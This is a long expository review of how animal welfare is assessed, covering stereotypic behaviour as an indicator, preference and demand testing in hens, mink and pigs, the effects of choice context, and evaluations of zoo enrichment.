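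Repetitive abnormal behaviour is a poor guide to how an animal feels at a given moment. Hens and mice on restricted food must be hungry from the first day, yet they took between three and eight days to begin pacing or climbing. Fights among neighbours are stressful for rhesus monkeys but did not set off bouts of pacing. Pleasant events often set off repetitive behaviour. Elephants weave, and mink and other carnivores pace, when they expect a meal. Calves suck on objects after drinking milk but not after drinking the same volume of water, and an unexpected extra meal makes hungry sows perform more of their repetitive behaviour. A keeper who sees a tiger pace before feeding time can't conclude that it is distressed just then, but the fact that it has developed a habit of pacing is more informative.

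Repetitive behaviour may also increase only once hardship passes a threshold, and stop increasing once it reaches a ceiling. In one experiment on mink, small cages and a lack of swimming water each had little effect alone, but together they increased pacing. In young parrots that lived in barren cages, repetitive behaviour increased for months and then levelled off, although the cages had not improved. If animals are below the threshold or at the ceiling, another hardship might not change their behaviour, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it did no harm.

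### Repetition in confined people

In a 1977 study by Deaton and colleagues, which Mason and Kitchenham cite, most prisoners of war reported pacing, exercising repetitively or performing rituals after four weeks in solitary confinement. Pacing increased with the number of weeks they spent there. Prisoners in ordinary jails also pace more the longer they are inside, and some develop rituals such as repeatedly folding the same clothes.

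When the Ceaușescu regime fell in Romania, visitors found tens of thousands of children in institutions where they had little food or affection and often spent their days confined to cribs. Between 50% and 80% of the children rocked back and forth on their hands and knees, or stood holding the railings and shifted from foot to foot. Their brains had also developed differently, including in the connections between cortex and basal ganglia. Some children kept rocking or banging their heads after families adopted them, especially those who had spent longest in an institution. The behaviour declined the longer they lived with a family, and it often stopped.

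But a substantial minority of the children in these institutions never developed such behaviour, and they were no less anxious and no healthier than those who did. Some of the prisoners of war did not pace either. Children of neglectful parents are unhappy but show no more repetitive behaviour than well-cared-for children; they tend to become apathetic. Around 70% of people worldwide experience at least one traumatic event, whereas obsessive-compulsive disorder, compulsive hair-pulling and compulsive skin-picking each affect between 1% and 4%. Repetitive behaviour is therefore very prone to false nulls in people, as it is in animals, and anyone who relied on it alone to detect hardship would miss most of it.

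People also perform repetitive behaviour when nothing is wrong. Autistic people may repeat movements when they are excited or absorbed in something, and many find this soothing. Some people who pull out their hair say it brings relief, and chewing gum can make people feel less anxious under stress. These reports support the rule against inferring emotions from bouts of repetitive behaviour. Such relief does not show that a person's life is going well in general, since people who compulsively pull out their hair are more likely than others to be anxious or depressed.

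### When stillness is the worse sign

In several cases, repetitive behaviour fails as an indicator because the animals have become inactive. During months of construction noise, carnivores in one zoo showed more signs of stress but paced much less because they were hiding. When researchers shut mink in a tiny catching cage for an hour a day, the animals' repetitive behaviour almost disappeared over the week and their inactivity rose sharply. In experiments by Martin Seligman and his co-workers, dogs given electric shocks cried and tried to escape at first, but became quiet and passive after several trials in which they could not get away.

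Some animals respond to hardship with inactivity by temperament. Cynomolgus macaques, close relatives of rhesus monkeys, tend to sit slumped when they are isolated or bullied. Among C57 mice kept in the same conditions, those with the least repetitive behaviour spend the most time sitting awake and inert, and give up soonest when researchers make them swim. These findings help explain why the quiet animals in a bad environment may fare worst. Mason and Kitchenham have also seen individuals stop their repetitive behaviour because they were sick or injured, on mink farms and in mouse laboratories where almost every healthy animal performs it.

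Correcting for activity can change a result. Brummer and colleagues kept coyotes in small kennels and in large enclosures, and recorded repetitive behaviour in 8–9% of observations in the small kennels and 6–7% in the large enclosures, only a small difference. But the coyotes were less active in the small kennels. Repetitive behaviour took up 17–19% of their active time there, compared with 8–10% in the large enclosures. These figures imply that the coyotes were active a little under half the time in the small kennels and more than 70% of the time in the large enclosures.

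Correcting for general activity can also prevent a wrong conclusion. Mink with balls and chew chains in their cages paced more than mink without them, but they were also more active in general. The difference in pacing disappeared when the researchers corrected for this, so it was not evidence that the toys had made the mink's lives worse.

Dividing by active time can also mislead, because an animal may be inactive for good reasons. Suppose it paces for 5% of the day and is active for half of it, so that pacing takes up 10% of its active time. If it then sleeps more soundly and is active for only a quarter of the day, the figure doubles to 20%, although it paces no more than before. The corrected coyote figures are convincing mainly because other signs support them. In the large enclosures the coyotes never hid, and their heart rates recovered faster after people disturbed them. An assessor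 therefore has to find out whether an inactive animal is asleep, hiding, or awake and slumped.

### Does the behaviour help animals cope?

Dawkins has argued that stereotypic behaviour is not a valid sign of welfare on its own. Some forms indicate poor welfare, she wrote in 2021, but others are part of how an animal copes and are "no more indicative of poor welfare than a chicken drinking". Mason and Latham had already proposed two ways the behaviour might help an animal cope. It may substitute for something the animal cannot do, which they called "do-it-yourself enrichment", or the repetition itself may be calming, which they called a "mantra effect". They added that the behaviour could continue without any present distress, because it has become a habit or because the animal has general difficulty stopping an action once it has begun.

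Some direct evidence suggests that repetitive abnormal behaviour can benefit the animal. Heart rates fall in rhesus monkeys after they bite themselves, and in horses while they crib-bite. *Stereotypic behaviour in horses lowers stress* describes an experiment in which 19 crib-biters and a group of other horses performed a learning task. The ten crib-biters that crib-bit during the task had less cortisol in their saliva after its first part than either the nine that did not or the other horses. But the groups did not differ in heart rate, and because the horses chose whether to crib-bite, those that did may have differed from the rest in some other way.

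Comparisons between individuals are weaker evidence still. If the animals that pace have lower stress hormones than their neighbours, pacing may have helped them, or the animals in the worst state may have become inactive and never started to pace. Mason and Kitchenham think partial coping is plausible but unproven.

Their main reply to Dawkins is that the behaviour does not help enough. If it fully made up for a barren cage, animals that perform it should not care whether they live in a barren cage or a better one, but in most species tested, animals prefer the better one. Groups in barren cages should also be as healthy as groups in better cages, but mice in barren cages are more anxious and more prone to disease, and they die sooner. Nobody would argue that pacing relieves a human prisoner so well that prison does no harm.

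One experiment did find what we would expect if repetitive behaviour let animals cope fully with poor housing. In 1991, Cooper and Nicol reported that bank voles kept for a long time in barren cages became indifferent to more natural enclosures as they developed repetitive behaviour. The behaviour may have made the barren cage as good for them as the alternative. But *Prevalence and Incidence of Abnormal Behaviours in Individually Housed Sheep* cites the experiment as evidence that such behaviour may go with a change in how the animal perceives its surroundings, and a vole might stop wanting better housing without being any better off. Age may also have contributed, since voles' preference for cover declines as they mature. The result cannot distinguish between these explanations, and no one has replicated it.

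Mason and Kitchenham acknowledge that most studies of housing preferences and health group animals that perform the behaviour with those that do not. This weakens their case against a strict version of the coping hypothesis, which concerns only the performers. For now, the evidence counts against the claim that coping makes bad housing harmless, but it doesn't show how much relief an individual animal gets from the behaviour.

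The coping hypothesis predicts that animals performing repetitive abnormal behaviour will have lower levels of stress hormones than others in the same poor environment, but attempts to test this have produced contradictory results, according to *Plasma cortisol and faecal cortisol metabolites concentrations in stereotypic and non-stereotypic horses*. The largest recent survey of the question, *Do stereotypies help or harm?* by Hildebrand and Zaleśny (2025), covers 99 studies: 70 of zoo animals and other captive mammals, 21 of horses and 8 of dogs.

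In 29 of the 70 studies of zoo and other captive mammals, cortisol and abnormal behaviour generally rose together. Only some of these 29 tested for a correlation in the same animals, and the results varied. Polar bears that paced more had higher cortisol. In capuchin monkeys, cortisol rose with head-twirling but not with pacing. In bonobos, it rose with hair-plucking in females but not in males, and in one study of elephants the relationship appeared in only one animal. In giant pandas, the relationship appeared when the females were in heat, which suggests that reproductive state can affect both measures.

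Some of the clearer results come from comparisons of housing. Sun bears in semi-captivity had lower cortisol and less stereotypic behaviour than bears in full captivity, and macaques housed in pairs had less of both than macaques housed alone. Small wild cats had higher cortisol in barren cages, but their cortisol did not always match how much they paced. This fits Mason and Latham's finding that stereotypic behaviour is a better guide to conditions than to individuals. But Hildebrand and Zaleśny did not calculate an overall effect, and they left out farm and laboratory animals, reasoning that standardised housing is often designed to minimise stress. That reasoning does not fit sow stalls, and it excludes many of the animals that other researchers have studied most. Since cortisol also rises with excitement, a correlation in either direction would be weak evidence about whether an animal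 feels bad.

### A lifetime of hardship in macaques

Repetitive behaviour sometimes continues after conditions improve, as it did in some of the adopted Romanian children. Rodents kept in barren cages until middle age may also continue it after moving to better ones. The behaviour may be a lasting effect of past hardship in an animal that now feels well, or the animal may still feel bad because the new conditions have helped less than people assume. Or the behaviour may reflect the sum of an animal's bad experiences over its life more than its present mood.

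*Ethological scars?* (Mason, Coleman, McCowan and colleagues, 2026) tested this last idea on 240 rhesus macaques in two American research centres. The study's dataset, *Abnormal repetitive behaviour and exposure to negative experiences in rhesus monkeys* (2026), describes the method. The study included every monkey in five rooms at each centre, all housed indoors in metal cages, alone or in pairs. Observers checked each monkey by camera about every five minutes, for three to four hours a day over four or five days, and recorded whether it was pacing, rocking, plucking its hair or doing something similar.

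The researchers also scored each monkey from 0 to 1 on each of 12 hardships, without knowing how it behaved. Two hardships concerned its present housing, namely living alone and having a cage low down or near the door. The other ten came from its records and included early loss of its mother, moves between cages, aggressive cagemates, the loss of a cagemate, time in hospital and use in research projects. Under one of the two scoring methods, a monkey that had changed cages 10 times would score 0.25 if the most-moved monkey had changed 40 times. The lifetime score was the sum of all 12 scores.

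Almost 60% of the monkeys performed some repetitive behaviour. At one centre, the behaviour increased with the lifetime score, and both present and past hardship contributed. At the other, past hardship strongly predicted the behaviour, but present hardship had little apparent effect. EARA, a European association that supports animal research, reports in *Repetitive behaviours in research monkeys linked to stress history* that the increase was around 50% for each additional source of stress. Hair-plucking was more closely tied to present conditions, while pacing and rocking were more closely tied to past ones.

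The result supports the idea that these behaviours can reflect an animal's past, but less strongly than it first appears. The main findings concern a measure that combines all the behaviours, and the researchers decided to combine them after seeing separate results for hair-plucking and for pacing and rocking. They included each monkey's age in the analysis, which matters because older monkeys have had more time to accumulate hardships. But they could not show that hardship caused the behaviour. Staff may separate a monkey from its cagemate or send it to hospital because it already injures itself, which would raise its hardship score.

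The study also weighted the 12 hardships equally, so losing a mother in infancy could count the same as a bad cage position. Faunalytics, an animal advocacy research group, adds in *Lifetime Hardship Predicts Repetitive Behavior In Macaques* that the study left out good experiences that might protect a monkey, such as a long time with its mother or a large outdoor enclosure. Jean Laurens, a neuroscientist in Germany whom EARA consulted, argued that the cages, about one cubic metre or less, were probably a major stressor themselves. The European Union requires at least 3.6 cubic metres for macaques, so the proportion of monkeys that pace or pluck may be lower there.

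About 40% of the monkeys showed no repetitive behaviour, and many of these had above-average hardship scores. They may have been more resilient, or they may have responded to the same hardships by becoming inactive, but the study could not show which.

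## Preference tests and what animals will work for

Pacing or hair-plucking can show that something is wrong with an animal's surroundings, but it is a poor guide to what the animal would prefer. Preference tests let the animal choose. The zoologist W. H. Thorpe, a member of the Brambell committee, proposed them in an appendix to its 1965 report. In *Preference and Motivation Testing*, Fraser and Matthews (1997) retell his example of African buffalo that had been penned before their release in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo returned towards the buildings and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of an office. Thorpe thought people could legitimately "ask" the buffalo which way of living they preferred, because the animals had experienced both.

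The reasoning behind the tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Given a choice, an animal takes what it wants more.
2. What an animal wants is usually good for it.
3. So an animal's choices usually show what would improve its welfare.

The main support for the second premise is evolutionary. Animals drawn to harmful places would have left fewer descendants, so most animals alive today should want things that helped their ancestors. On the feelings account of welfare, the argument is shorter, since animals presumably seek places where they feel comfortable and leave places where they suffer. Dawkins recently defined welfare as health and having what one wants, which makes the premise partly true by definition. People reason similarly when they treat a customer's purchases, or a user's choices between AI systems, as evidence of what is good for that person.

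### Hens choosing floors and housing

The Brambell committee objected to "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal netting, as a cage floor because it thought hens' feet could not grip it well. It recommended a heavy rectangular mesh instead. Hughes and Black later tested floor materials in pairs, one in each half of the cage, and recorded how long hens spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but overall they leaned towards the chicken wire.

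This was awkward for the committee, which had reasoned from the shape of the hen's foot, and it was evidence that sensible people can be wrong about what a hen finds uncomfortable. It did not show that chicken wire was a good floor. The hens may have found all the materials about equally bad, and the time a hen spends on a floor is a poor guide to the injuries that floor may cause later.

A few years later, Dawkins (1977) used the method to compare types of housing in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* She gave hens free access for 12 hours to both a battery cage and a much larger indoor pen, and found no preference between them. She then put hens in a T-shaped maze, where one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. These hens tended to choose the run.

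Dawkins suggested that the hens in the first experiment may not have seen the pen as different enough from the cage, since both were indoors and the pen differed mainly in its size and wood-shaving floor. Choices in the maze also depended on where the birds had lived. Hens that had lived outside chose the run very consistently, while hens from cages tended to choose the cage at first and changed after a few minutes in the run. The early trials alone might have led Dawkins to conclude that caged hens like cages.

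Even a consistent choice may matter little to the animal. In most experiments, differences between animals help to hide small effects, but in a preference test the same animal usually meets all the options at about the same time and place, so the test can detect a very slight preference. Fraser and Matthews compare a person's preference for grapes over cherries with a preference for living in a house over living in a dungeon. Both might be perfectly reliable, but only the second is evidence that the person would be badly off without their choice.

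### Raising the price

Researchers can gauge how much an animal wants something by making it give up something else. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens would enter cages so small they could hardly turn around if that was the only way to reach litter, the loose material in which hens scratch and dust-bathe. In another of her experiments, hens chose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but no litter, after 0, 3 or 12 hours without food. After three hours without food, their desire to eat was about as strong as their desire to dust-bathe.

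A demand test raises the cost of a single resource and records how much of it the animal continues to take. Economists summarise such responses with the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount taken ÷ percentage change in the cost

Suppose a pig has to press a plate 10 times for each portion of food and 10 times for each short meeting with another pig. The experimenter then raises both requirements to 11 presses, an increase of 10%.

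| | Taken at 10 presses | Taken at 11 presses | Change in amount | Elasticity | Total presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 100 portions | 98 portions | −2% | −0.2 | 1,000, then 1,078 |
| Company | 100 meetings | 85 meetings | −15% | −1.5 | 1,000, then 935 |

Demand for food is inelastic, meaning that the amount the pig gets falls by a smaller percentage than the work required for each reward rises, so the pig does more work in total. Demand for company is elastic, so the pig does less work in total as each reward requires more. Matthews and Ladewig ran a real experiment of this kind in 1994, raising the number of presses required for each reward from 1 to 30. Their pigs pressed more and more for food and got a fairly constant amount, but they did not press enough to keep getting the same amount of company.

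Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that how hard an animal will work for something indicates how it feels about its situation. If it keeps working for something as the effort required increases, withholding that thing is very likely to cause suffering, and designers of cages and pens should provide it first.

Her best-known demand experiment, from 1983, limited the time hens had for food and litter. They spent 2, 4 or 8 hours a day in a pair of connected cages, one with food and water and the other with litter, and had neither food nor litter for the rest of the day. With eight hours they spent a good deal of time in the litter, but with only two they cut that time in order to eat. These preliminary results suggest that the hens did not treat litter as a necessity in the economist's sense. But the experiment compared litter with food, and a hen may care a great deal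 about something and still put eating first.

Different methods can produce opposite results for the same resource. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, reported that hens gave litter a low priority relative to extra space, whereas Dawkins's hens had squeezed into tiny cages to reach litter. Lagadic and Faure's hens had to peck a key to enlarge the cage. Fraser and Matthews doubt that this is a fair test, because hens naturally peck to get food but walk to get into a new area. A hen that wants more room may not readily learn to peck for it.

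Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003) argue in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand* that elasticity is also flawed, because it ignores how much work an animal has to do to maintain its consumption. A mink might visit a tunnel twice a day however heavy the door is, and a pool 40 times a day when the door is light but 30 times when it is heavy. Its demand for the tunnel is perfectly inelastic and its demand for the pool is not, yet when the doors are heavy it does 15 times as much work to reach the pool.

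Kirkden and colleagues consider an alternative called the consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most effort an animal would have made and the effort it did make. If a mink would push up to 1 kg for its first visit of the day, 0.7 kg for its second and 0.4 kg for its third, and the door weighs 0.4 kg, its surplus is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0, or 0.9 kg.

### What mink will pay to swim

Critics of fur farming argued that caging frustrates mink because wild mink patrol long territories and hunt in water. Defenders replied that farmed mink are healthy and breed well, so they must have adapted to their cages. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) tested whether caging frustrates mink, using eight males and eight females.

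Each mink lived in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One compartment had a pool of water 20 cm deep, and five others each had a raised platform, a nest box of hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The researchers left the seventh empty to measure how much the mink valued extra space alone. They weighted the doors with 0 to 1.25 kg and kept each weight in place for a week. The experiment was a "closed economy", in which the mink had no free supply of these resources at other times.

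The pool came first on all four measures of value. The mink put the most total effort into reaching it and pushed the heaviest doors to get there. The pool also had the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand. The researchers calculated elasticity as the slope of a graph of visits against door weight on logarithmic scales. The agreement is reassuring because the measures have different weaknesses, but they all use the same record of mink pushing doors.

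The researchers therefore also shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol in their urine. It rose by about 50% when they had no food and by about 34% when they had no pool, but did not rise when they lost the nest box or the empty compartment. The manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, calls the response to losing the pool "indistinguishable" from the response to losing food. That may be too strong, because its test statistic for the difference, 2.47, would normally be significant with 14 animals. When the mink were shut out of the pool, cortisol also rose most in those that became most active, so part of the rise may reflect activity.

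Later studies had mixed results. *To swim or not to swim*, by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, reviewed them in 2008. The review received money from two fur-trade associations, and Cooper, of the 2001 experiment, was a co-author. All 16 mink in that experiment used the pool, but in another study 14 of 40 never entered the water. Mink in two later experiments worked about as hard for a running wheel as for a pool. When Warburton and Mason repeated the test of shutting mink out in 2006, the animals scrabbled to get in, but their cortisol did not rise significantly. A Finnish team did find a rise, which was largest in the second week and then declined.

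Vinke and colleagues suggest that a locked door may be frustrating whatever is behind it. This cannot fully explain the 2001 result, because the mink did not respond to losing the nest box or the empty compartment as they did to losing the pool. Vinke and colleagues also suggest that the mink may have liked to drink from the pool and become thirsty without it, which could raise cortisol. In an earlier experiment, mink worked to swim even when they had a free bowl of water, so thirst is unlikely to be the only reason they value a pool.

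The review's central claim is that mink do not want to swim until they have tried it. Swimming would then be an incentive "that induces its own motivation", as running in a wheel may be for rodents. The main evidence is that mink that have never had a pool do not consistently show more stereotypic behaviour than mink that have one. This evidence is weak, because most of the studies were small and used adults whose habits may already have been fixed, and because poor welfare often does not show up as stereotypic behaviour.

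If the claim is right, the 2001 experiment shows that mink mind losing a pool, but it doesn't show that farmed mink are frustrated by never having had one. They might still be missing a pleasure. Philosophers discuss a related problem in people, called adaptive preference, in which getting used to limited options shapes what someone wants.

### When a choice is a poor guide to what the animal wants

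Animals often choose what they know. Sows that had lived on concrete at first strongly preferred it to metal and plastic floors, but the preference weakened over the next few weeks, perhaps because they needed time to become confident about walking and lying down on the other surfaces. Thorpe's buffalo may have gone back to their pens for a similar reason. They were used to the pens, and the park was strange and smelled of lions.

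Animals' preferences also change with circumstances. An early experiment on whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete gave inconsistent results, and later work explained why. Pigs like straw for foraging but hardly care about it when drinking. They choose to rest on it when the air is cool and avoid it when the air is warm. Sows want it much more just before they give birth, when they would normally build a nest. Someone designing a pen therefore needs to know how pigs' preference for straw varies with these conditions.

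The design of the apparatus can affect which option an animal chooses. In one experiment, sows about to give birth tended to use the narrowest of three stalls, and the experimenter concluded that sows prefer small spaces. In a second experiment, they strongly preferred the widest. The stalls in the first experiment had solid sides and open ends, so the narrow one may have felt more enclosed. Sows could also walk straight through those stalls but had to back out of the ones in the second experiment. Fraser and Matthews recommend repeating experiments with somewhat different equipment, because using the same equipment again would reproduce this kind of error.

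Many early experimenters measured how much an animal wants something by how long it spends with it. Sumpter, Foster and Temple (2002), in *Assessing Animals' Preferences*, give reasons to doubt this measure. A hen may need a nest for only a small part of the day, but that time may matter to her as much as all the rest. And an animal that wanders at random will spend more time in the larger of two pens.

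Measuring how much an animal eats can also mislead. Cows usually finished one food and then the other whether they had a slight preference or none, so the amounts eaten were equal in both cases. The length of the reward matters too. Poultry Hub (2016) describes an experiment in which hens chose between company and peat moss. The time they were allowed with the peat affected their motivation, so a hen that turns down two minutes of dust-bathing might accept twenty.

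### When what the animal wants is bad for it

An animal can only avoid dangers it can detect. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but they generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at concentrations that kill them. Sometimes an animal must also learn to connect what it detects with the harm. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour but not by its colour or the size of its pellets. They can presumably see the difference, but they do not readily connect the look of a food with a later illness.

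Animals sometimes choose food better than their first choices suggest. Forbes and Kyriazakis (1995), in *Food preferences in farm animals*, report that animals at first reject food with a bitter flavour, but return to eating normal amounts within a few days if it is nutritious. A taste test lasting an afternoon would show only the initial rejection. The animals seem to learn what a food does for them, and this affects their choices more than an inborn liking for sweetness.

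Delayed harm is a bigger problem for preference tests. In 1978 the poultry scientist Duncan drew attention to trap-nests, boxes that a hen can enter to lay an egg but cannot leave until someone lets her out. Hens keep using them, even though they may spend several hours inside without food, water or company. Duncan thought it more likely that a hen acts on her urge to lay, and that what happens afterwards hardly affects her choice, than that she doesn't mind confinement or wants a nest enough to put up with it. He wrote that animals "cannot be expected to weigh up the long-term consequences of their decisions".

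Hens have some ability to wait for a larger reward. *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment in which hens could peck one key for 3 seconds of food after a 2-second delay, or another for 22 seconds of food after a 6-second delay. They generally chose the longer delay. But waiting a few seconds for more of a familiar reward is little reason to think that a hen at the door of a trap-nest considers how she will feel three hours later.

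Choices can also mislead when every option is bad. Sumpter and colleagues point out that an animal's preference for one environment over another does not show that it likes the first or suffers in the second. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* similarly warns against inferring that a mouse suffers without a piece of laboratory equipment just because it prefers to have it. Hughes and Black's hens could choose only among wires and meshes, so their choices could not have shown whether they would have preferred a floor of earth to all of them.

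An animal's choice is most informative when it concerns something the animal feels at the time. Some vets had claimed that passing a pulsed electric current through a sheep, which holds it still, makes shearing less distressing. Jeffrey Rushen trained sheep to run along a passage to a pen, where people restrained all of them and also gave some the current. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became harder to move along the passage. This was good evidence against the vets' claim, because the sheep had experienced the treatment and nothing suggested that it had a delayed benefit they could not appreciate.

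Fraser and Matthews set three conditions for drawing conclusions about welfare from animals' choices. Researchers must show that a test captures what the animals want across the relevant circumstances, and must measure how strongly they want it. The choice must also lie within the animals' senses, understanding and capacity for feeling, and must not require them to weigh a present benefit against a later one. Fraser and Matthews advise testing the kinds of choice that the species evolved to make and the individual makes in ordinary life. A hen choosing between two nesting places meets these conditions fairly well, unlike a hen choosing whether to enter a trap-nest.

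### Choices that depend on the other options

Suppose a test meets all these conditions and finds that hens choose bedding B twice as often as bedding A. Researchers usually assume that adding a third bedding, C, would leave that ratio unchanged. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, shows that whether the ratio stays the same depends on how animals make decisions.

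The usual assumption holds if an animal gives each option a fixed value and chooses each in proportion to its share of the total value. But an animal might rank the options on each feature and add up the ranks, which takes less mental effort and usually gives similar results. The two methods give different results with Bateson's numbers, which we can imagine are scores for the comfort and cleanliness of three beddings. A lower sum of ranks is better.

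| | Comfort | Cleanliness | Total score | Sum of ranks, A and B only | Sum of ranks, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 40 | not offered | 5 |

An animal that adds up ranks is indifferent between A and B when they are the only options. Adding C pushes B down to third place for comfort and leaves A's ranks unchanged, so the animal now prefers A, even though neither A nor B has changed and C is a bedding it would not choose. Marketers use the same effect on people. In one study, researchers shifted sales towards an expensive brand of baked beans by stocking small cans of the same brand at a proportionately higher price.

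An animal's measured preference can also shift when an option is added, because some of its choices are random. Suppose a hen picks her favourite option in 60% of trials and in the rest chooses at random among all the options, including her favourite. With two options, she takes her favourite in 80% of trials and the other in 20%, a ratio of four to one. With three, she takes her favourite in about 73% and each of the others in about 13%, a ratio of five and a half to one. The ratio rises even though she likes her favourite no more than before, because some of her random choices now go to the third option.

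Bateson lists seven studies of honeybees, starlings, grey jays and hummingbirds, and in all of them adding a third option changed the preference between the original two. In some of the experiments on jays and hummingbirds, the addition made one of the original options more popular in absolute terms. Random mistakes cannot produce that result, which suggests that these birds compare options with one another instead of giving each a fixed value. All seven studies concerned food, so they don't show how often this happens when animals choose housing.

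Resources can also replace or complement each other. Mink valued toys much less than the pool, but both may satisfy an urge to play, so toys might be worth more to a mink without a pool. Mink valued the raised platform more than toys, but they tended to use it to dry off after a swim, so it might be worth less on a farm without a pool. A farmer who can afford only one addition to a cage therefore cannot rely on the ranking from an experiment with seven compartments. Researchers would have to test that addition without the others.

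Some evidence suggests that hens have orderly preferences. Nicol and her colleagues at Bristol repeatedly offered individual hens pairs of complex environments, with different places to forage, perch and nest. The hens usually made the same choice in at least five of six trials. Those that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more often than expected by chance. *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, a more recent study that used an automated test, reports that 13.3% of the mice's choices between foraging items did not fit a consistent ranking.

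The Bristol result is good evidence that hens don't choose at random, but it does not fully answer Bateson. The hens chose between only two environments at a time, and an animal can choose consistently across pairs and still change its preference between two options when a third is added.

### Do hens fare better in the conditions they choose?

If hens choose what is good for them, other indicators of welfare should be better in the environments they prefer. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues were the first to test this, in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens* (2009). They moved 60 hens through a series of environments over 40 weeks, recorded more than 100 behavioural and physical measures for each bird, and let the hens choose between the environments.

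In the environments they preferred, hens had lower body temperature and blood glucose and reacted less to unfamiliar things. They also digested their food better and groomed themselves more. But many measures that scientists had accepted as signs of welfare did not appear to be related to the hens' choices. With so many measures, a few would probably match those choices by chance, and Nicol and colleagues offered their findings as a starting point for further tests.

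A larger difficulty was that hens differed in which environment they preferred. In a follow-up study, Paul and colleagues therefore distinguished housing that most hens prefer from housing that a particular hen prefers. Hens in either kind of preferred housing foraged on the ground more and had lower pulse rates when handled. Those in housing that most hens prefer also had stronger leg bones. Hens in housing that they individually preferred had lower blood glucose. The earlier experiment found the same, so the glucose result is less likely to be due to chance.

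The judgement bias test infers mood from how animals respond to ambiguous cues. On this test, hens in housing that they individually preferred were more "optimistic" after 6 weeks but not after 24, and their optimism was unrelated to the other indicators. *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses* reports a separate experiment in which hens spent a median of 95% of their time on the enriched side when they could also enter a plainer pen, yet their judgement bias hardly changed. It is hard to say whether such results count against choice as a measure of welfare, against the judgement bias test, or against the idea that there is a single state for both to measure.

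Nicol argues that only a hen can tell us what really matters to her, so her preference can serve as a "gold standard" for judging other indicators. For this to work, the tests have to be fair and suit the birds' senses, and the choices have to be stable. Preference tests are hard to run on commercial farms, so their best use may be to find out which simpler measures inspectors can trust there. Bateson mentions Nicol's earlier argument that giving an animal what it wants may still be best for its welfare even if its choices no longer serve its evolutionary interests, as long as its health does not suffer badly.

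Preference is more persuasive as a "gold standard" for feelings than for welfare in general, since a hen's choice of pen is weak evidence of the state of her bones. Treating preference as the standard also makes any indicator that doesn't match it look faulty. Paul and colleagues, including Nicol, avoided this by treating choice as one fallible measure among several, and found that the measures did not converge on a precise state of welfare.

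Preference tests are most convincing when combined with independent knowledge of an animal's condition. Many laying hens break their keel, the bone that runs along the breast. Nicol describes an experiment in which hens learned to associate a clearly marked place with an opioid painkiller. When later given a choice, hens with fractures went to that place, but hens without fractures showed no preference for it. Without that comparison, the injured hens' choice would not have shown that they were in pain, because opioids can be pleasant in themselves.

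## Enrichment trials

In an enrichment trial, keepers or researchers change an animal's surroundings or routine in a way they expect to improve its welfare, and then look for changes in its behaviour, hormones or health. This lets them study the effects of giving an animal something, beyond the choices recorded in a preference test.

Suppose a zoo wants to know whether a puzzle feeder, which makes an animal work to get its food out, would reduce a bear's pacing. Observers first record the bear's behaviour in ordinary conditions for a few weeks as a baseline. They then add the feeder and keep recording in the same way. If pacing falls from 20% of the bear's time to 12%, the feeder may be the reason, but so may cooler weather or the end of the school holidays. Or the keepers may have acted because the bear was pacing unusually often, in which case it would probably have paced less a few weeks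 later anyway. The observers therefore take the feeder away. If pacing returns to 19%, and drops once more when they put the feeder back, another cause could explain the changes only if it came and went at the same times as the feeder.

Observation alone cannot rule out other causes. A survey might find that bears with puzzle feeders pace less than bears without them, but zoos that buy feeders may also have larger enclosures and more keepers.

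Many zoos plan enrichment with a routine called SPIDER, which stands for setting goals, planning, implementing, documenting, evaluating and readjusting. They often neglect the later steps. *Putting the “E” in SPIDER* (Alligood and Leighty, 2015) cites a survey of 238 professionals at 60 zoos, about half of whom said nobody regularly recorded the results of enrichment.

### Food puzzles, hiding places, companions and training

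Alligood and Leighty collected 94 zoo trials published between 2002 and 2014. In 37, the animals had to work for their food. Other trials added objects, scents, sounds or new structures. Eight added other animals, four used training, and three blocked the animals' view of something, as Rotterdam Zoo did with its tigers.

One change can create a need for another. Eastern blue-tongue lizards walk more and gain less weight in larger enclosures, but they are also more inclined to hide, so *Environmental enrichment for captive Eastern blue-tongue lizards (Tiliqua scincoides)* recommends giving them places to hide. Animals tend to explore more when they cannot predict their mealtimes, but they may become aggressive if a door that opens before meals also opens at other times. Alligood and Leighty report a suggested compromise of feeding animals at irregular times but always sounding a buzzer first.

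In training, a person rewards an animal for doing something on request, such as holding still for a vet. In one study that Alligood and Leighty describe, 12 chimpanzees showed less abnormal behaviour and more friendly behaviour after a training programme began, and the change lasted throughout the day. That is more convincing than a change only during sessions, because an animal busy with a trainer or a puzzle has less time to pace, however it feels.

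### How often enrichment reduces stereotypic behaviour

Swaisgood and Shepherdson (2005), in *Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals*, found that enrichment came with a statistically significant fall in stereotypic behaviour about 53% of the time. Shyne (2006), in *Meta‐analytic review of the effects of enrichment on stereotypic behavior*, pooled 63 results from 54 studies of zoo mammals. In 57 of the results (90%), the animals performed less of the behaviour with enrichment than at baseline.

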